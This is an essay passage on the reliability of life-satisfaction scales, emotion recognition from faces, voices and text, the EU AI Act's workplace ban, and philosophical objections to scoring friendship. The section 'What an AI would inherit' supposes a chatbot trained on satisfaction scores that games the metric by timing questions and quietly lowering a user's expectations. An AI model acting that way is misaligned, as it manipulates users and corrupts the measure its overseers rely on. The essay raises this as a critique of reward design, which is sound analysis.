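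The average C across the whole sample was 0.184. Kaiser and Lepinteur prefer 0.174, the average for the 883 people who passed the checks, corrected for people who had not bothered to move the sliders far enough. About 36% of people said they meant the steps to be equal. Roughly another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5.

They describe this as mild, which is fair on a scale from 0 to 1. But sliders left in their random starting positions would have averaged about 0.3, so the typical person's steps were noticeably more even than chance but far from perfectly even. People may also be poor at describing how they answered a question a minute ago.

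So it helps that Kaiser and Lepinteur got similar results in other ways. They asked people to rate how tall they were from 0 to 10 and then give their actual height. Comparing the average height of the people who gave each answer shows the size of each step without asking anyone to introspect, and C came out at 0.14. The same test with weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.235 in another. This method assumes that people use height and weight scales as they use a life satisfaction scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur think this is reasonable because other research has found that people's scale habits carry over from one subject to another. When they told a random half of another sample to treat the steps as equal, the difference in answers between the halves implied a C of about 0.12.

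### What unequal steps do to published results

Kaiser and Lepinteur repeated the calculations in 73 economics papers on wellbeing published from 2010 to 2025. The papers contained 28,522 coefficients, which are estimates of how much people's answers differ with one factor, such as unemployment, when the other factors stay the same. For each coefficient that relabelling could reverse, they calculated the smallest C that would do so.

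If the scale is purely ordinal and any relabelling is allowed, about 60% of the coefficients can change sign. If C can be no higher than the 0.15 to 0.20 that people typically showed, about 25% can.

The share is as high as a quarter partly because 81% of the coefficients were for background factors that the papers never printed, many of them close to zero. The estimates that the papers drew conclusions from reversed less often, and those that were statistically significant at the usual 5% level almost never reversed at plausible values of C. Relabelling could change an estimate's significance more easily than its sign. About 85% of the estimates that had only just reached the 5% level could lose significance under a plausible relabelling, while nearly all of the strongest ones stayed significant under any relabelling.

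Relabelling the scale could reverse 41% of the wellbeing results in the five leading economics journals, compared with 56% for attitudes to risk and 58% for trust, which economists also measure with scales. Economists who reject happiness data for this reason should be equally doubtful about much of the rest of their subject.

The relative size of two effects is much less certain than their direction. Kaiser and Lepinteur show this with data on 1.2 million Americans. Unemployment was associated with an answer 0.662 points lower, and each unit of log income with an answer 0.402 points higher. The ratio is 1.647, so making up for unemployment would take e^1.647, or about 5.2, times the original income. For someone on the median income of $54,000, that is an extra $226,000 a year. If C can be as high as 0.2, that extra income could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

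Nine of the published studies included both unemployment and income, and they varied much more. At plausible values of C, the average ratio between the two effects could be anywhere from 2 to 5. Because income enters as a logarithm, a ratio of 2 means it takes about 7 times the original income to make up for losing a job, and a ratio of 5 means about 150 times. Neither figure is a reliable price for unemployment, and these studies don't necessarily measure cause and effect. We can be fairly confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but we can't say precisely how much money would make up for it. The council's choice between debt advice and a park also depended on how large one effect was relative to another.

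### Is one person's 6 another person's 6?

The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* separates two requirements for adding up people's scores. Each person's reporting function must be linear, so that every point represents the same change in feeling, and the points must mean the same thing for different people and at different times. Everyone's answers could meet the first requirement even if a point represents a bigger change for one person than for another.

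Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, illustrates the problem with wealth. If richer people are more likely to say they are satisfied, they may really be more satisfied, or they may just need less satisfaction before they say so. Bond and Lang note that a survey with three possible answers cannot separate these explanations. When surveys had four or more, they could test whether different groups used the scale in the same way, and each time they found that the groups did not. The test assumes that happiness follows a bell curve or a stretched version of one, so that assumption may have failed instead.

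Barrington-Leigh found that Canadians chose 0, 5 and 10 on the 0–10 scale more often than the distribution of their other answers would predict, and that people with less schooling did this most. He suggests that people who are less comfortable with numbers choose from only a few easy options. If so, a 10 from one person might mean the same as an 8 from someone who uses all eleven numbers. When he corrected for this in an early draft of the paper, education and income made more difference to life satisfaction than in the usual estimates.

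Oparina and Srisuma estimated from a survey of 35,000 British households that women overstated their life satisfaction compared with men. This might explain why women often report more satisfaction despite having lower incomes and worse health. The estimate relies on errors in people's answers being unrelated to measures of their mental health and neuroticism, an assumption nobody can test directly. The main influences on life satisfaction were the same with and without correcting for these errors.

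The philosopher Michael Plant defends comparing people's answers by treating a survey as a conversation. People know that whoever asks for a number from 0 to 10 wants an answer they can understand. With no instructions, the obvious way to cooperate is to space the numbers evenly and take 0 and 10 as the worst and best that people actually experience. If most people do that without discussing it, their answers will be roughly comparable. Kaiser and Lepinteur's sliders support the claim about even spacing, since over a third of people said they had meant exactly that. They provide much less evidence about whether people agree on what the ends of the scale mean.

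Country averages give some further evidence that people use the scale in similar ways. They run from about 3 to nearly 8, and Barrington-Leigh notes that living conditions help explain the differences both between and within countries, which would be hard to account for if everyone had a private scale. But he also describes a survey of Indigenous people in the Canadian Prairies whose average was similar to that of other Canadians, although their circumstances were far worse. Unusually, their most common answer was 10. They might really be satisfied with lives that outsiders judge harshly, or they might use the scale differently, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

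The same doubt applies to one person over time. If Ruth said 6 last year and says 6 today, her life may not have changed, or she may have fallen in love and raised her idea of what a 10 would be. The economist Mark Fabian calls this scale norming, and argues that it undermines the use of life satisfaction scores to judge policy. It is a particular problem for major life events, because they are the most likely to change what people think a good life is.

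Researchers can correct for some of these differences by asking everyone to rate the same thing, such as the life of a fictional person, and seeing who gives high numbers and who gives low ones. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues have worked on such corrections. In the experiment by Cooper and colleagues, people rated five fictional lives, from someone with a job they loved to someone too ill to work or to see their family. The correction works only if people picture the same life from the same description.

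Random assignment is a more powerful solution to a narrower problem. In Goff's example, Swedish lottery winners reported more satisfaction than losers for many years. Generous and strict raters were equally likely to win, so differences between them cannot explain the gap. Goff shows that if winning affects everyone's happiness in the same direction, the average answers will show that direction even if everyone uses the scale differently. If winning helps some people and harms others, the average answers may not show which group is happier on average. The method also fails if winning changes how people use the scale.

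### Do people know how satisfied they are?

Ruth could use the scale perfectly and still be wrong about her life. The philosopher Daniel Haybron argues that people can be badly mistaken about how they feel, even in the moment. We tend to notice strong, sudden emotions and miss lasting background ones. Ruth might be tense at work for months and realise it only on the first day of a holiday. If asked before then, she would have sincerely said she was fine.

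He also doubts that life satisfaction tracks how well a life is going, because how satisfied we are depends partly on the attitude we think we should take. Someone with a painful illness might say 8 because she thinks it is right to be grateful, while someone with an easy life might say 6 because he thinks being content is complacent. Both have understood the question and answered honestly, but the difference between their scores reflects their values more than how well their lives are going.

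The best-known evidence that people misjudge their experiences comes from a 1993 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Thirty-two men each held one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for a minute. In another trial they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which was still unpleasant but a little less so. When the researchers asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% chose the longer one.

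The longer trial was the same as the shorter one, plus another half-minute of discomfort. The men reported their discomfort as it happened, so the researchers could compare these reports with the men's memories. Suppose the discomfort is 8 for the first minute and 6 for the last half-minute. The total, added up each second, is 480 for the short trial and 660 for the long one. But memory seems to depend mostly on the worst moment and the last one, and little on how long the experience lasted. The average of those two moments is 8 for the short trial and 7 for the long one, so people remember the long one as better.

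If Ruth judges her life in the same way, her 6 will depend too much on the worst and most recent parts of it. A hedonist has good reason to prefer asking her how she feels at random moments through the day and adding up the results. A defender of the life satisfaction question can reply that it asks for Ruth's judgement rather than a total, and that her judgement is the right thing to ask for if she cares more about how her life is turning out than about how many pleasant hours it contains. This reply works less well for the cold water experiment, because it is hard to think of a reason to want the extra 30 seconds, and the men seem to have misremembered.

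Smaller influences can also change people's answers. Oparina and Srisuma describe experiments in which people rated their lives more highly after finding a coin in a photocopier, getting a chocolate bar or watching their football team win. Some of these effects have since proved hard to reproduce in larger studies. In a national survey such influences mostly cancel out, because people's teams win and lose in about equal numbers. They would not cancel out if whoever asked the question could also control them.

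### What an AI would inherit

Suppose the company trains its chatbot to raise its users' average answer to the life satisfaction question. This is much better than rewarding thumbs-up ratings or seconds of contact, because the question is about the user's whole life, which a pleasant conversation doesn't change much. The chatbot might help people find work or repair friendships. But the company has also taken on all the assumptions behind the average.

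One assumption is that a point is worth the same to everyone. Suppose that when a bad month turns into a good one, Ruth moves from 5 to 7 and her neighbour, who uses more of the scale, moves from 3 to 8. If the two are equally hard to help, the chatbot earns 2 points for helping Ruth and 5 for helping her neighbour, so training will push it towards helping people like her neighbour. A survey researcher can treat such differences as noise, but a system trained to raise the score will exploit them.

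The average also ignores who gets the points, so raising someone from 9 to 10 counts as much as raising someone from 2 to 3. Cooper and colleagues asked 300 people in the United Kingdom to choose between certain and risky outcomes for themselves, and between more and less equal outcomes for society. Most were willing to give up some average satisfaction to avoid the worst results, and they cared more about inequality in society than about risk to themselves. These preferences were unrelated to their politics. Even if every step on the scale were the same size, people could still think that the person at 2 should come first. Cooper and colleagues conclude that the plain average is a poor target for policy, and suggest that designers of AI systems face the same choice.

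Advice about trade-offs would rest on the least reliable numbers. If Ruth asks whether to leave a secure job for a better-paid one that might not last, a chatbot trained on life satisfaction data has to weigh income against the risk of unemployment. Published estimates of the ratio between the two range from 2 to 5, even without unusual assumptions about how people use the scale.

The chatbot could also learn when and how to ask. It could make each week end well, as the cold-water trial did, or ask right after good news. The company should have someone else send the survey at random times, which would prevent some of this.

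It is much harder to prevent the chatbot from changing what the numbers mean. Suppose it often mentions people who are worse off than Ruth and gently discourages her from applying for another promotion. After a few months her idea of a 10 is more modest, and she answers 8 although nothing else in her life has changed. If the company ran a randomised trial, users with the chatbot might report more satisfaction than those without it. That result would be misleading, because random assignment makes the comparison fair only if the treatment doesn't change how people use the scale. Ruth may also really be better off wanting less, as some philosophers have thought, but she would answer 8 whether or not that were true.

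## Reading emotion from faces, voices and text

Ruth might answer 8 because she has stopped expecting much, or because the chatbot asked her just after good news. The company could try to avoid both problems by not asking her. Her phone has a camera and a microphone, and she types to the chatbot every day, so a program called an emotion recogniser could estimate her feelings from her face, voice or words.

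### Building an emotion recogniser

Developers first collect clips of people's faces or voices, typically thousands of them. Several people label each clip with a word such as "happy" or "sad", and the developers use the most common answer. They then feed the clips to a model, a program with many adjustable settings, which outputs a probability for each label. If it gives "sad" a probability of 0.3 for a clip that people labelled sad, training adjusts the settings slightly to raise that figure. After many rounds, the developers test the model on clips they kept out of training and count how often its most probable label matches the human one.

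Suppose Ruth is disappointed but smiles at the colleague who got the promotion she wanted. Five people watch a clip of this and all choose "happy". If their choice is treated as the correct answer, a model that outputs "disappointed" is marked wrong. A model could match the observers on every clip and so repeat all their mistakes.

Developers can instead ask the people in the clips how they felt and use the answers as labels. This is better if the goal is to measure feelings, but the model then learns to predict self-reports. If two people feel the same but use the scale differently, the model is penalised for giving them the same score.

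In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on faces and feelings, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) point out that researchers often call either kind of agreement "accuracy". They looked for a bodily measure that could settle who was right and found none. When people are angry, their skin conductance (a measure of sweating) can rise, fall or stay the same. Some brain-imaging studies have found patterns of activity that distinguish emotions, but the patterns differ between studies.

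People's faces, their sweat and their own answers often disagree about which of two moments was angrier, so none of them is a safe standard for correcting the others. The makers of thermometers had no independent check either, but any two decent thermometers would at least agree on which of two rooms was warmer.

Developers can build a program that detects only facial movements, such as a lowered brow or a raised lip corner, and leave inferring the emotion for later. Such a program can be checked against a fairly good standard, because trained people can record these movements using a catalogue called the Facial Action Coding System, and experts agree with one another fairly well. According to Barrett and colleagues, programs matched the experts more than 90% of the time on well-lit photographs of posed faces. In a 2017 contest, 38 programs trained on a million images scored below 83% on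 photographs from everyday life.

Even 83% overstates how well the programs work, because most movements are absent from most photographs. If 10 photographs in 100 show a raised eyebrow, a program that never reports one is right 90% of the time. Researchers therefore also use the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of reported movements that are real and R is the share of real movements that the program reports. A program that never reports a raised eyebrow scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The contest entries scored below 0.65. Barrett and colleagues expected such programs to improve, but even a perfect one would show the company only that Ruth's lip corners went up.

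### How often do angry people scowl?

Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence for what they call the common view, that anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise each have their own facial signal. A scowl is a good sign of anger only if angry people usually scowl (reliability) and people who aren't angry usually don't (specificity).

The largest analysis in the review pooled 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes, with a range of 11% to 35% across individual emotions. The strength of the expected expression had an average correlation of 0.31 with the measure of emotion, so it accounted for about a tenth of the variation. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett says angry people scowl about 25% of the time. Pocket's *Facial Expressions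 Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives about 35%, counting partial scowls. The rest of the time, angry people may cry, smile, or widen their eyes and gasp.

Specificity is harder to judge because few studies report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion. Suppose a call-centre worker is angry in 100 of 2,000 moments and scowls in 25 of those 100. Suppose she also scowls in 5% of the other 1,900 moments, because she is concentrating or the screen is too bright. That adds 95 scowls, so only 25 of her 120 scowls, or 21%, come from anger. A program that detected scowls perfectly and reported anger each time would be wrong in about four of every five reports and would miss three-quarters of her anger. The 5% is invented, but anyone selling such a program needs to know the real figure.

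Smiles can also be a poor measure of happiness. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other smiled in the way researchers long thought was a spontaneous sign of real happiness, with raised cheeks and wrinkles at the corners of the eyes. Whether a winner was interacting with an audience predicted this smile better than how happy the winner reported feeling.

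People produce the expected faces much more consistently when asked to pose an emotion. A model trained on posed photographs would therefore learn what people believe an angry face looks like. Using good actors does not solve the problem. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) describes photographs of professional actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 kinds of emotion, the actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with even moderate consistency. Observers also judged the photographs differently when they could read the scenario, and a camera pointed at Ruth would not have that information.

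The labels also depend on who does the labelling. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea and Maori in New Zealand read the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western researchers call fear as a threat or a sign of anger. Research with the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in faces (*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers*, 2020).

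### The case that faces carry more information

The psychologists Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner also think that six fixed faces are too few, but they conclude that researchers should measure expressions in more detail. In their semantic space theory, emotions vary along many continuous dimensions, so one face can be partly amused and partly embarrassed. This gives them a reasonable objection to the 22% figure, which counts how often people made one particular face. Someone who is angry and doesn't scowl may still be showing anger in another way. In a commentary published with the 2019 review, they and two colleagues proposed also measuring voices, head movements and posture, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

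The best evidence for reading emotion from faces comes from filming people and asking them what they felt. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024) reports on 45,231 recorded reactions from North America, Europe and Japan. A neural network trained on the recordings found 12 dimensions of facial expression that were associated with differences in reported feeling, though individuals varied enormously. Because the people in the recordings supplied the labels, this is evidence about their feelings, or at least about what they reported feeling.

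*Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024) found that 21 of 28 dimensions of facial expression, including joy, boredom and pain, had very similar meanings to observers across cultures. This supports using labels from observers in more than one country, but it can't show that a person making a pained face is in pain.

Critics doubt that the number of dimensions researchers find reflects emotion itself. *Investigating the Structure of Emotion* (2025) describes how Cowen and Keltner began one influential study with a list of 34 emotions, collected 2,185 short videos meant to evoke them, and asked viewers which they felt. Barrett and others have suggested that the study's statistical method favours the categories that researchers chose in advance. If so, Cowen and Keltner found many distinct emotions partly because they gave viewers many words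 to choose from.

Both sides accept that faces carry information about feelings and that no expression always means the same thing. They disagree about how much of the variation follows rules that a program could learn without knowing the person's situation. A weak link between faces and feelings can still be useful across tens of thousands of clips, because individual oddities tend to cancel out. For example, a film studio could probably learn from the faces of a large audience which of two scenes was funnier. Ruth's phone has only one face to work from, so on the present evidence its guess is unreliable.

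Cowen founded Hume AI, which sells models for scoring faces and voices. But in *Can AI "detect" emotions?*, published by the company, Brooks (2024) rejects the idea that AI can detect emotions at all. Brooks says that Hume's models score expressions on more than 48 dimensions, and that each score predicts how people would interpret the expression if they saw or heard it in isolation. For Ruth's smile at her colleague, a high score for joy would mean that strangers who saw only the smile would probably call it joyful. That prediction would be correct, and agreement with observers is the right way to test it.

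But the company's customers will usually want to know whether a caller is upset rather than what strangers would say about a clip. Brooks hopes the technology will improve people's wellbeing. It can do that only if a person's expression is a good enough guide to what they feel or need, and observers' labels cannot establish that.

### Predicting wellbeing from what people write

Ruth's smile hides her disappointment, but she might well tell a friend about it in a message. People can name a feeling and give its cause in writing, so text ought to be a better source than faces. Early results were modest, though. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, predicted people's life satisfaction from their Facebook updates, and the predictions correlated at 0.36 with the users' own answers.

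Asking people directly about their lives works much better. In *Natural language analyzed with AI-based transformers predict traditional subjective well-being measures* (2022), Kjell, Sikström and colleagues asked 608 people to describe in their own words how satisfied they were with their lives and how much harmony there was in them, then to fill in standard rating scales on both. The language model BERT turned each description into a long list of numbers that reflected its words in context, so that "great" in "I feel great" differed from "great" in "a great personal loss". The researchers fitted an equation to predict the ratings from these numbers and tested it on people whose answers they had not used in the fitting. Predicted and actual scores correlated at 0.80 for life satisfaction and 0.85 for harmony.

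Kjell and colleagues argue that this correlation of 0.80 approaches the theoretical limit. When people take the life satisfaction scale twice, their two scores correlate at about 0.82 to 0.84, and no other measure should match the scale much better than it matches itself. This limit is a little too low. If the two scores differ because of random error, each contains some of it, and a perfect measure would correlate with either one at about √0.84, or 0.92. The result is still impressive.

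The predicted scores for satisfaction and harmony had a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.85 for people's actual scores, so the predictions distinguished the two less well. The model seems to have picked up mainly how positive people were about their lives in general.

A model's scores would also leave out information in the text even if they correlated more closely with people's own ratings. Suppose Ruth writes that she has given up on promotion and is content with less, and then answers 8. Her words show that her idea of a good life has changed, which the 8 conceals. Training rewards the model for outputting 8, because the rating is the label, so its score leaves out the change that a person would see in her answer.

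Newer studies have tested programs on harder tasks, such as following one person's mood from day to day. In *Estimating Longitudinal Changes in Workday Happiness From Daily Report Texts Among Employees* (Hayashi, Ito and colleagues, August 2026), employees of two Japanese companies wrote a few lines about each workday and rated their happiness from 0 to 10. The researchers trained a version of BERT on 1,725 reports from 92 people at an advertising company, then tested it on 652 reports from 11 people at an electronics manufacturer. They also asked a small general-purpose language model, with no training for the task, to estimate the happiness rating for each test report.

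For nine of the 11 people, the estimates reached a correlation of 0.40 with the ratings, the benchmark the researchers had chosen as promising. The general-purpose model did best, reaching 0.81 for one person, but for another, who often used the phrase "a nice day that...", both models' estimates had almost no relationship to the ratings, with correlations of about −0.05. A third person answered 8 every time, so the researchers could not calculate a correlation, but the models' estimates for that person went up and down. The text and ratings alone can't show whether the models were reacting to harmless changes of wording or the employee's days really varied and 8 was a polite habit.

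Language models do worse when they have to guess from facts about people. In *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models survey profiles of 64,000 people in 64 countries, covering details such as income, health, education and political attitudes but including nothing in people's own words. When the models predicted each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10, their average error was between 1.57 and 1.80 points. An ordinary regression fitted to some of the survey's real answers was off by 1.37. Access to those answers gave the regression an advantage, and stronger models have come out since, so the size of the gap matters less than the pattern of the mistakes.

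The errors were largest for the least satisfied people, those who answered 4 or below, and larger in poorer countries. The models gave too much weight to education, and too little to income and to how free people felt. They also understated the differences between countries. After adjusting for people's circumstances, countries' average answers ranged from 2.1 points below the American level to 1.0 above it, but the models' estimates were mostly within half a point of it. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru report more satisfaction than comparable Americans, and the models did not predict this even though they were given each person's country. A government that used such estimates to decide where to spend money would be most likely to misjudge the people in greatest need.

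### The European ban

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, putting into service or using AI systems to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons (*Artikel-5-Verbote*, 2026). Companies that break this rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data. *Emotionserkennung verboten* (2026) gives facial expressions, voice, posture, pulse and eye movements as examples of such data.

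Forsal.pl's *Algorytm typuje pracowników do zwolnienia?* lists the European Commission's examples of what this rules out, including software that analyses the faces and voices of call-centre staff, scores the emotional tone of video meetings, or uses cameras to track how satisfied shop workers look. The Commission also applies the ban to job interviews and probation, according to Forsal.pl's *AI odrzuciło twoje CV?*.

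The exceptions are narrow. A system may detect that a driver is falling asleep, but an employer can't use the safety exception to look for burnout in people's faces. The Commission allows some personal training, such as a program that helps someone practise speaking, if the results never reach the personnel department or affect the person's job.

Lawmakers gave their reasons in recital 44 of the Act's preamble. They doubted the scientific basis of these systems, citing limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had identified the same three shortcomings in the research on faces. Lawmakers also noted that, given the imbalance of power at work and in education, an intrusive system could lead to unfair treatment.

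A recogniser that was nearly always right would resolve the scientific doubts, but it would be even more intrusive, because employees could no longer keep a bad mood private. It might not stay accurate, either. If a call-centre worker's bonus depends on sounding cheerful, she will learn to sound cheerful, and her score will rise regardless of her mood.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and survived a July 2026 revision of the Act that relaxed other parts. Denmark's regulator has finished its first checks on prohibited uses of AI, including telemarketing, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026). California is moving towards its own ban, according to Santiago's *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (2026).

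Outside work and education, the European rules are looser. The European Parliament wanted to ban police from inferring emotions too, because of doubts about reliability, differences between people and cultures, and bias. The final Act only classes such systems as high-risk, and Bouchagiar argues in *Leave Us Alone, But Also Let Us Be Opaque* that this leaves too many exceptions. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the July revision postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

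Text is mostly outside the ban as well, because written words are not normally biometric data. An employer who estimated happiness from daily reports, as Hayashi and colleagues did for research, would probably not break Article 5, though data protection law would still apply. The ban also does not cover the company that makes the chatbot Ruth talks to at home, and that company already has everything she has typed to it.

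## Whether friendship and love can be scored at all

Suppose the company combines everything it has on Ruth, including her messages, her ratings and a record of Daniel's visits, and offers to score her friendship with Daniel. Most of the problems so far have been with instruments, and better ones might solve some of them. Several philosophers think better instruments would not help here, because something is wrong with the attempt itself.

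### Weighing a friend against money

The philosopher Joseph Raz put forward a well-known version of this view in The Morality of Freedom (1986). He imagines someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would refuse, and the offer itself would make them indignant. Raz thinks these reactions are part of what it is to have a companion or friend, and that social conventions determine which reactions count.

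He then asks what people who react this way must believe. Chang (2001), in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, reconstructs his answer as an argument by elimination. Suppose Ruth refuses a million dollars to end her friendship with Daniel. Her refusal expresses a very high regard for the friendship, so she can't believe it is worth less than the money, or the same. If she believed it was worth more, she ought to be willing to buy a friendship like it, and people refuse to do that too. The only belief left is that friendship and money are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

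Raz concludes that a "belief in incommensurability is itself a qualification for having certain relations", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. In his view, people who prefer money to friendship are incapable of having friends, though he does not say they have made a mistake.

People do move away from friends for better-paid jobs, and nobody is outraged. Raz replies that work and friendship are both parts of a life, which people may balance as they see fit, but that taking cash to stop seeing someone is different because of what it symbolises.

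Chang's simplest objection is that Ruth can surely think her friendship with Daniel is worth more than a dollar and still be his friend. Chang also points out that if two things are incomparable, neither is better than the other. Someone can think that chocolate mousse is incomparable with cheese and crackers without revering either, so believing that friendship is incomparable with money can't express a high regard for friendship. She suspects that the argument is appealing because people also use "incomparable" loosely, as when they call a great pianist incomparable and mean far better than the rest.

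The elimination also misses a possible ranking. Ruth might think it best never to exchange friendship for money in either direction, second best to have the friendship, and third best to have the money. She would then refuse both to sell a friendship and to buy one, while still believing that friendship is better than money. Raz accepts that this ranking would explain the refusals but denies that most people think this way. Chang doubts that people would always refuse to buy. She imagines a lonely rich person who could give God a yacht in return for a shared history with a friend, and thinks this person would and should accept.

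Chang herself proposes that some friendships are "emphatically" better than a sum of money, meaning they remain better however much money is added. Not every friendship qualifies. She judges a distant friendship with her butcher, which consists of slightly forced small talk, to be worth less than a million dollars' worth of goods.

A score can represent a friendship that no sum of money would buy. Suppose m million dollars scores 10m/(m + 1), so that one million scores 5, nine million scores 9, and no sum reaches 10. If Ruth's friendship with Daniel scores 12 and her friendship with the butcher scores 4, the second has a price of about $667,000 and the first has none. The numbers are invented, and the example doesn't show that such a scale would be correct. But it shows that measuring a friendship need not mean pricing it, so people's refusal to sell their friends doesn't prove that friendship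 can't be scored.

Raz is more convincing about conduct. If an app calculated that a helpline gave Ruth more comfort per hour than Daniel did, and she dropped him for that reason, she would be a bad friend even if the calculation was right. That is a reason not to act on a score in certain ways, but it isn't an objection to a researcher asking Ruth how close she feels to Daniel, because the researcher isn't offering her anything in exchange for him.

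### Different kinds of valuing

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argues in Value in Ethics and Economics (1993) that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much. Some call for respect, others for affection, honour or awe. In a later essay she imagines someone who can save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks ordinary moral thinking would have them ask what they owe each of them, not which of the two is worth more. Putting both on one scale would suggest that the aim is to maximise the total, as if a second friend could make up for a neglected mother.

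Anderson also holds that a comparison of two goods' overall value can be true only if making it serves some practical purpose. She thinks it would be foolish to rank every work of art ever made, so there is no true ranking of them. By the same reasoning, "this friendship is worth an 8" might be neither true nor false. Of the arguments in this section, this one comes closest to ruling out every score.

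But this objection stops applying once a comparison has a use. Chang imagines a judge at a youth art contest who has good reason to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti, because the judge must choose between them. Similarly, researchers who want to know whether close friends hug for longer need a rating of closeness. They don't need to know what a friendship is worth overall, which is what Anderson objects to measuring.

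Chang also argues that Anderson expects too much of comparisons. A Monet is aesthetically better than a child's finger painting, and we can know this without a unit of beauty. One friendship is better than another if it is as good in every respect and better in at least one. Comparing two things also does not commit anyone to getting as much as possible of either.

These replies defend comparison but not scoring. A score out of ten is a shared unit, and training a chatbot to raise it means trying to maximise it. Chang herself says that Anderson's argument shows the limits of a shared unit and the inadequacy of principles of maximisation. The company plans to use both a shared unit and maximisation, so most of Anderson's objection still applies to its plan.

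The company might reply that people rank their relationships whenever time is short. If Ruth's sister has a birthday on an evening when Daniel is ill, Ruth has to decide whom to see. But she would be ranking their claims on her that evening, and she might choose differently if Daniel were well. A record of several hundred such evenings would be better evidence of who matters most to her, but it might mostly show which of them had needed her more.

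### When neither matters more

In another argument, which does not depend on indignation, Raz compares a successful career as a lawyer with one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal, because a slightly better legal career would still not clearly be better than the musical one.

Suppose Ruth thinks neither Daniel nor her sister matters more to her. On a single scale they must have the same score, say 8. Her sister then starts to ring every Sunday, which makes that relationship slightly better, so its score rises to 8.1 and her sister now ranks above Daniel. But Ruth may sensibly deny that a weekly phone call settles which of them matters more. If she is right, no two numbers can describe her relationships, because either two numbers are equal or one is larger.

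Chang thinks that such cases reveal a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither was more creative, and their work is too different for them to be equally creative. To show that we can still compare them, Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that such a small difference can't make a comparison impossible, so we can also compare Mozart with every other sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo.

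Other philosophers do not accept that there is a fourth relation. Some think that one option is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Others, such as John Broome, think that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so some cases have no definite answer. If they are right, a single score for each relationship might not be wrong in principle, but a score given to a decimal place would be more precise than anyone could justify.

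Using more than one score avoids much of the problem. Suppose Ruth rates Daniel 9 for reliability and 6 for fun, and her sister 6 for reliability and 9 for fun. The Sunday calls are fun and raise her sister's fun rating to 9.5. That relationship is now better, as long as Ruth gives fun any weight at all, but Daniel still ranks higher if she cares much more about reliability. A plain average hides the effect of her priorities, because it moves her sister from 7.5 to 7.75 and ranks her above Daniel, who stays at 7.5. This is therefore an argument against using a single score, but not against using several.

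Doing without a single score has its own drawback. If two careers are on a par, someone may reasonably swap law for a slightly worse career in music, then that for a slightly worse one in law, and so on until they are much worse off. One reply is that careers go well only for people who stick with them, and the same is surely true of friendships. Developers can't rely on that reply, because preference training needs a single reward signal. They can collect separate ratings for reliability and fun, but they still have to decide how much each one counts.

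### A life that only feels good

The American philosopher Robert Nozick's objection applies to scores that record only feelings. In Anarchy, State and Utopia (1974) he asks whether we would plug into a machine that gave us pleasurable experiences for life. Most people say no, and Nozick concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel. Suppose Ruth plugs in and the machine gives her the experience of a friend like Daniel. A perfect record of her feelings would not show that anything was missing, just as it would not after a hug from someone who only seemed fond of her.

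Hedonists can reply that people don't always choose what is good for them. People might also refuse the machine for reasons unrelated to their own wellbeing, such as a duty to those they would leave behind, or because they can't really imagine a machine that never breaks down.

Another reply is that people prefer to keep whatever life they already have. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man comes to your door, explains that your whole life so far has been a computer program, and asks whether you would like to be unplugged. De Brigard put questions of this kind to 72 American undergraduates and varied what they were told about life outside. He concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they know, whether or not it is real, so their refusal to plug in is not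 evidence that they value reality.

Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, also thinks this preference for the familiar best explains the usual answer. When he asked people to choose for a stranger, in a story designed to weaken that preference, the share who favoured the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than for Nozick's original story.

One weakness of De Brigard's reversed story is that unplugging would mean losing everyone you know, so people who chose to stay may have been attached to their friends and family and not just to the familiar. De Brigard (2025) adds in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning there. But real people control the other characters in Second Life, so friendships there can be real. Its users' experiences are much weaker evidence about a world in which Ruth would be the only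 person.

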